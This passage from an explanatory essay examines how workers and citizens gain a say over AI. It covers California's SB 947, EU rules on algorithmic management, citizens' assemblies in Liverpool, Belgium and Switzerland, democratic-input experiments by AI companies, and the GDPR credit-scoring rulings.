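Few American workers have a union that could win such terms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 5.9% of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. California unions have therefore also asked legislators to protect all workers. The first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, passed in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, and the National Law Review reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Its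 successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline or dismissal based only on software | Banned | Banned |
| Notice before the employer uses the software | To workers and job applicants | None |
| Notice after a decision that relied mainly on software | Yes | Yes |
| The worker's own data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
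| Independent contractors | Covered | Probably not covered |

Suppose a warehouse in Fresno uses the packing tool in 2028, and the tool recommends dismissing a packer. If the warehouse relies mainly on that recommendation, a person must first check it against other evidence, such as her supervisor's evaluations. If the reviewer can't confirm the recommendation or finds it misleading, the warehouse must not use it. If the warehouse dismisses the packer, she gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her.

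The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) also lets the reviewer rely on the data that produced the score. If a faulty scanner missed a third of the worker's parcels, the score and the data would match, but both would be wrong. A careful reviewer would ask the worker's supervisor, but the law does not require this.

The employer is also the first to decide whether it relied "primarily" on the software, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring tools need a bias audit. SB 947 is stricter in one respect, because once someone shows that software played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. But a packer who gets no notice may never learn that software was involved. SB 7 would have required the warehouse to tell her before using it.

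Legislators weakened SB 947 before passing it. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages and covered "deactivation", the term apps use for cutting off a driver, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Under the final law, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the rules, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes an early ban on software that predicts employees' future behaviour. Legislators narrowed this to a ban on predicting and punishing the use of legal rights.

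Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of nine AI bills that unions had made a condition of supporting any presidential campaign. The two he vetoed concerned health care. One of the new laws, AB 1883, bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. AB 1883 may not solve her problem, since an employer might argue that such software measures performance and not emotion.

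These laws restrict employers but don't require them to consult anybody. In a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, welcomed them but said there was "still a long way to go" before workers had a say in how employers use AI. SB 947 does give unions something to bargain with when an employer dislikes its rules. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and contains its own protection against management by algorithm.

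### Europe's duty to inform

The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. High-risk systems include software that is used for hiring, assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour or evaluates their performance. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it, along with other rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. A separate ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes, has applied since February 2025.

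The duty to inform gives workers no right to object. It would change little for the German mail-order company, which already has to tell its works council. It would matter more at a small firm in a country where employees rarely have representatives. The Act lets national governments protect workers more strongly, so it does not weaken German co-determination.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. The Parliament wants the law to require employers to consult workers before introducing such systems, and to have a person make the final decision on hiring, pay and dismissal. It also wants the law to cover self-employed people who work alone.

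The Commission has taken up the subject while preparing a broader Quality Jobs Act, but has not committed to the Parliament's text. It began consulting employers' associations and unions on the act in December 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. Governments and the Parliament would then have to agree on it, so workers could not expect new rights for several years.

### Evidence on workers' influence

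The best evidence on co-determination predates today's AI and mostly concerns company boards. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German reform that freed many new stock corporations from having to give workers a third of their board seats. They compared companies founded before August 1994, which had to keep the seats, with similar companies founded later, which did not. This is a much fairer comparison than one between companies that chose different arrangements. They found no effect on wages. If anything, companies with worker directors invested more, which contradicts the fear that workers' power drives investment away.

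In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. In *Voice at Work*, Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared changes at companies above and below that size. Employees were no less likely to quit, and job quality improved slightly at most. Productivity and companies' chances of survival rose a little. A 2008 expansion of shop-floor representation, which is closer to what works councils do, had similarly small effects. Interviews suggested that representatives mainly helped workers and management share information.

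These results weaken the case against worker representation more than they strengthen the case for it. They don't show what happens when representatives can withhold consent to a particular tool, as German works councils can. Most studies of works councils compare companies that have one with companies that don't. Large, old companies are more likely to have a council, and employees sometimes elect one because the company is in trouble, so these comparisons are weak evidence of a council's effects.

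The evidence on AI itself is weaker. In early 2022 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. This is only a correlation, and employers that consult their staff may also train them better and buy better software. The survey also relied on workers' own assessments of the effects.

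An experiment in Indian garment factories gives stronger evidence, though only about surveying workers, which is a weaker form of voice. Just after a disappointing pay rise, Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham randomly chose some workers for an anonymous survey about their jobs and supervisors. Those workers were then less likely than the others to quit or miss work. Being asked seems to have helped by itself, so an employer may be able to keep staff content with a survey without changing anything.

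### People without a representative

German employees have to set up a works council themselves, and fewer than half of those in the private sector have one. A council represents only the staff of its own workplace, not the people elsewhere who label data for the AI tools used there, although their work may be the worst part of making those tools. In January 2023 *Time* reported that an outsourcing company had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. A works council at one of OpenAI's customers in Germany would probably never hear of these workers.

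The EU has done more for people who get their work through apps. Under its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, platforms must tell workers, including the self-employed, about automated monitoring and decisions. Employees' representatives also have a right to be consulted and to be assisted by an expert, whom the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The directive does not cover data labellers in Kenya.

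Even workers with strong rights may not use them. In Austria, an employer needs the works council's consent for monitoring that affects human dignity. But Eurofound, an EU research agency, found in *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance* that councils and employees did not make full use of the law, often because they lacked expertise. German works councils' right to an expert helps, though a council still has to know enough to ask for one and to question the expert's answers.

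Workers have less say over job losses than over monitoring. If the mail-order company decides to replace its call centre with a chatbot, the works council can demand negotiations and usually a compensation plan for the staff, but it cannot stop the closure. In July 2025, moderators at TikTok's Berlin office went on strike over the company's plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. The union was demanding better severance pay, which suggests it had little hope of saving the jobs.

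California's SB 951 will give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, but only after the employer has decided on them. If a company stops replacing call-centre staff who leave, there may be no layoffs to report. Consultation could still help if it began when the company was choosing what to automate, since staff might propose using a chatbot for routine questions and moving people to harder ones.

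### Delay, red tape and competition

Employers complain most about delay. A vendor may update its software every month, and negotiations with a works council can take longer, so a company that needed new consent for each update could never catch up. A framework agreement can solve much of this by setting general limits, for example on who sees individual scores, and requiring new talks only when a change affects those limits. Employers can also avoid some delay by involving the council before signing a contract with the vendor.

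Another objection is that broad rules burden harmless tools. In *Veto Request*, state senator Steven Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 regulated even low-risk software and decisions in which a person also took part. The California Farm Bureau made a similar complaint about SB 947 in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026). The objection is fair when a company would have to send notices about a scheduling calendar, but much weaker against SB 947, which requires notices only after software has largely decided a dismissal or disciplinary case. Legislators could have met Newsom's objection by limiting advance notice to software that can affect discipline, pay or dismissal, but they dropped advance notice altogether.

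Ius Laboris also warns that companies may fall behind foreign competitors if they cannot keep up with new software. The German and Finnish studies found no such damage from worker representation, but they covered a time when companies changed their technology more slowly. A six-month dispute over a packing tool could cost a company more today than it would have in 1994. The conciliation committee can end a dispute by deciding it, but German law sets no general deadline for the decision.

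## Citizens' say over AI

Most people affected by an AI system don't work for the organisation that uses it, so they cannot bargain over it as employees can. They may still have a collective voice, for example through a citizens' assembly that helps set the rules in advance. Or they may have individual recourse, meaning a right to an explanation of a decision about them or a way to appeal it. If software wrongly refuses a woman housing benefit, an appeal could get her the money, but the software might keep making the same mistake with others. An assembly could recommend that the council stop using it, but she would not get the money that way.

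### Four days in Liverpool

In March 2025, 59 residents of the Liverpool City Region in north-west England spent four full days discussing AI and the use of personal data. The region's combined authority, a partnership of local councils led by a mayor, paid for the assembly. The authority convened it with a local NHS programme and a University of Liverpool research centre, according to the Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025).

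The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in selection by lot, wrote to 21,000 households. It drew names at random from those who replied, adjusting the draw to get a mix of ages, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The assembly considered what "trustworthy and beneficial" innovation with data and AI would look like in the region, and how residents, policymakers and experts should work together to achieve it.

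Residents spent the first two days learning about AI and the last two drafting principles. At their tables, they wrote about 80. On the final day, the chair merged these into 22, which the residents then ranked. In an independent evaluation, *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025) report that some residents did not understand how the chair had shortened the list. But 30 of the 31 who answered the last survey were happy with the final text.

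*The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) has 11 principles. Organisations that sign it should list their AI projects in a public register, in plain English, and name who is responsible for each project and whom to contact to challenge an algorithm's decision. People should always be able to opt out of data sharing and AI use. An independent review should check at least every two years whether the signatories are keeping their promises.

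All three convening organisations signed letters of support. The combined authority replied that it would start by writing the principles into its new rules on handling information. Its cabinet member for innovation, Liam Robinson, said at the launch in July 2025 that the authority had already begun to use the charter (Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter*).

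The authority formally accepted everything, but the charter has no legal force, and the signatories mostly have to police one another. The one resident who was unhappy with the charter thought nobody could enforce principles that lacked measurable targets. The first independent review, due by the summer of 2027, should show whether the register exists and whether anyone has used it to challenge a decision.

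### Who set the question

The Liverpool questions assumed that the region would use more AI. Residents set conditions, but nobody asked them whether a council should use AI at all to decide on benefits. Before the assembly, some of the organisations involved had worried that residents would want humans to make every decision. Beckett and Fryer-Smith write that the upbeat speakers on the first day prevented this. More controversial uses of AI did not come up until the third day.

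Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of Belgium's panel of 60 citizens on AI, which met over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they call the panel "citizenwashing", a show of consultation that lends legitimacy to policies already shaped by big technology companies. The experts came mainly from universities, consultancies and business, with no trade unions or digital rights campaigners. When early discussions were more critical of AI than the organisers expected, the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last weekend.

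The timing supports this criticism, since EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. But the citizens did more than repeat what industry wanted. In their report, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), they warned that monopolies held by a few companies could endanger democracy and suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining.

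Belgian officials responded to the citizens' panel on AI mostly with thanks. *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, by Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs, describes a closing event at which the prime minister said the results "can feed into" EU policy. It does not mention any proposal that the government promised to adopt.

An organiser can also have a stake in the outcome. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. One of the centre's professors gave the main introduction to AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 20 proposals, including an independent audit body, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and long-term public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may well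 have favoured research funding anyway, but an organiser without a stake in the result would have been better placed to run the assembly.

### Panels run by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles for training it. Participants voted online on short statements and added their own. The researchers kept the statements with broad support and trained a small model on them. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles and was about as good at language and maths.

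In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test "democratic inputs to AI", such as online deliberation about how a chatbot should answer contested questions. Around that time, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could help settle AI policy. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. It changed some passages and rejected other suggestions.

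These exercises affected a product more directly than the Belgian panel affected any law, because the company that asked the question could also change the model. But the company chose the question and could ignore the answer. It asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release it or how fast to build the next one. Letting people vote on a chatbot's behavior does not make a company more accountable to its users, which is what participants in an early exercise by OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project wanted, according to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister.

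### Whether deliberation changes minds

Participants in the three European assemblies generally became more positive about AI. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Of the 28 people the evaluators tracked in Liverpool, 14 became more positive about AI's effect on society, three became more negative and five did not change. The other six had started with no opinion.

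These figures cannot show why people's views changed. Neither the Belgian nor the Liverpool organisers surveyed a comparison group, and the speakers in both places tended to emphasise AI's benefits. Participants might have become more worried if they had heard mainly from people whom software had wrongly accused of fraud.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford University brought together more than 500 American voters for a weekend of discussion and surveyed a similar group that stayed at home. Participants moved closer together on many of the issues that most divided Republicans and Democrats, such as immigration. Deliberation can therefore change views, but the result does not show that informed people will generally come to like AI.

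### Whether governments act on the results

The best-known test is the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", then accepted all but three. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up 10% of the proposals unchanged. The government's own count was much higher because it included measures it had adopted only in part. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

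The OECD reported much better results in 2020. In about three quarters of the assemblies and panels for which it had data, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. But it had this data for only 55 of nearly 300 cases, and authorities probably keep better records of recommendations they have carried out. Many of the panels also dealt with local matters such as planning, where a council can act on its own and powerful industries have less to lose.

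A legislature can commit in advance to responding properly to citizens' proposals. In German-speaking Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must give reasons if it rejects a proposal. A bill in France's Assemblée nationale would go further by turning a convention's proposals into draft legislation. After the first chamber voted, the convention would have two months to comment on the text. Parliament could still reject the text, but it would have to do so openly.

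Other legislatures are more reluctant. The German Bundestag has decided to close its unit for citizens' assemblies, according to *Humanistische Union kritisiert die Auflösung der Stabsstelle für Bürgerräte im Bundestag* (Dingeldey). The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, wants parliaments to be required to consider assemblies' recommendations. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025 (RTÉ) and had to repeat the call in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

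### Small groups, costs and technical questions

Forty people are too few to measure public support reliably. If 24 of 40 randomly chosen people back a proposal, support among the whole population could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. Volunteering also biases the sample. In the Swiss case, 44% of those who answered the initial survey had a university-level education, compared with 49% of those willing to give up four days. The organisers corrected for this in the final draw, which brought the share down to 38%. They had less success with political balance, as people on the right made up 11% of survey respondents but only 8% of the assembly.

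Consultations open to everyone can still produce biased results. France's council on AI and digital technology received 6,122 responses to an online consultation and acknowledged some "community bias" in the results (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*). In May 2026, California's online programme, Engaged California, also invited all residents to discuss AI, and officials will use their views to write an action plan (Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy*, 2026).

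An assembly is more useful for finding out what people recommend, and why, after they have heard the arguments. Agreement between separate panels is also stronger evidence than a large majority in one. The Belgian and Swiss citizens wanted people to stay in control of AI's decisions. So did a 24-member Irish jury on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

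Cost limits how often governments can hold citizens' assemblies. The French convention cost more than €5 million. The Belgian organisers paid each participant €320, or about €19,000 in all, and also had to pay for facilitators, interpreters, child care and hotels. The Belgian total is small for a national government deciding how to use AI in its benefits system, but large for a small council buying one chatbot.

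The technical side of AI makes some questions difficult for citizens to decide. Liverpool's residents mostly discussed AI in general, without distinguishing software that finds patterns in medical records from software that writes text. A group like this should not decide how to test a model for hacking ability, but it could choose among the conflicting definitions of fairness for a hiring or benefits program.

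### National panels and global products

A Belgian citizens' panel cannot tell a Californian company how to train its models. At most, it can persuade the Belgian government, which has one of 27 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers. Local assemblies have more influence over the organisations that use AI. For example, Liverpool's combined authority can refuse to buy a model even if it can't change it.

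Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued that citizens around the world should help govern AI. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist, was then advising OpenAI's grant programme. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists several ways to organise this, including a single global assembly and linked discussions in many countries. Companies have found it easier than governments to work across borders. In 2023 Meta paid for a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. But no global body could make a company follow a global assembly's advice.

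### Why not leave it to legislatures?

Elected legislators already speak for the public, and voters can remove them, which they cannot do with members of a citizens' assembly. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Her argument is strong against giving an assembly the final decision, but weaker if the assembly advises a parliament that remains responsible.

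Elections also provide little information about voters' views on particular uses of AI. A voter may choose a party for its tax policy and never learn its position on benefits software. Polls can help somewhat, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad idea of how people judge different proposals. Ireland has combined assemblies with referendums. Its assemblies discussed same-sex marriage and abortion before all voters decided on them in 2015 and 2018, respectively. This approach would suit a few large questions about AI, such as whether police may use live facial recognition, but not the hundreds of smaller ones that public bodies face every year.

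### A refused loan

A citizens' assembly comes too late to help someone whom software has already turned down. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret.

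Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law allows them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

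In February 2025 the court ruled on what an Austrian customer could learn about the automated credit check that had stopped her from getting a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. It held that the credit agency had to explain in plain terms how it had used her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the material and decide how much of it she may see.

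If OQ's explanation had revealed somebody else's unpaid phone bill, OQ could have had the record corrected and asked a person to reconsider. But if the bill had been OQ's, the lender could have heard OQ's objections and refused again.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills a gap by covering decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. Colorado's 2026 law gives people similar rights.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado's 2026 law |
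|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Serious ones by software alone, including scores a lender relies on heavily | Serious ones based on most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, even if a person decides | Important ones, such as on lending or housing, that software materially influences |
| What a refused applicant can get | Human intervention and a chance to contest | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
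| Timing | Since 2018 | Due from August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems wait until December 2027 | From January 2027 |

Article 86 gives no right to appeal, so the explanation it requires is useful mainly as evidence for a complaint under another law. Colorado does offer an appeal, but a company could argue that having a person review every refusal would cost too much.

These rights depend on the applicant using them, and many people do not know that software was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that this lack of awareness makes harm more likely and that gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. The public register in Liverpool's charter would help people find out, but only about organisations that have signed the charter.
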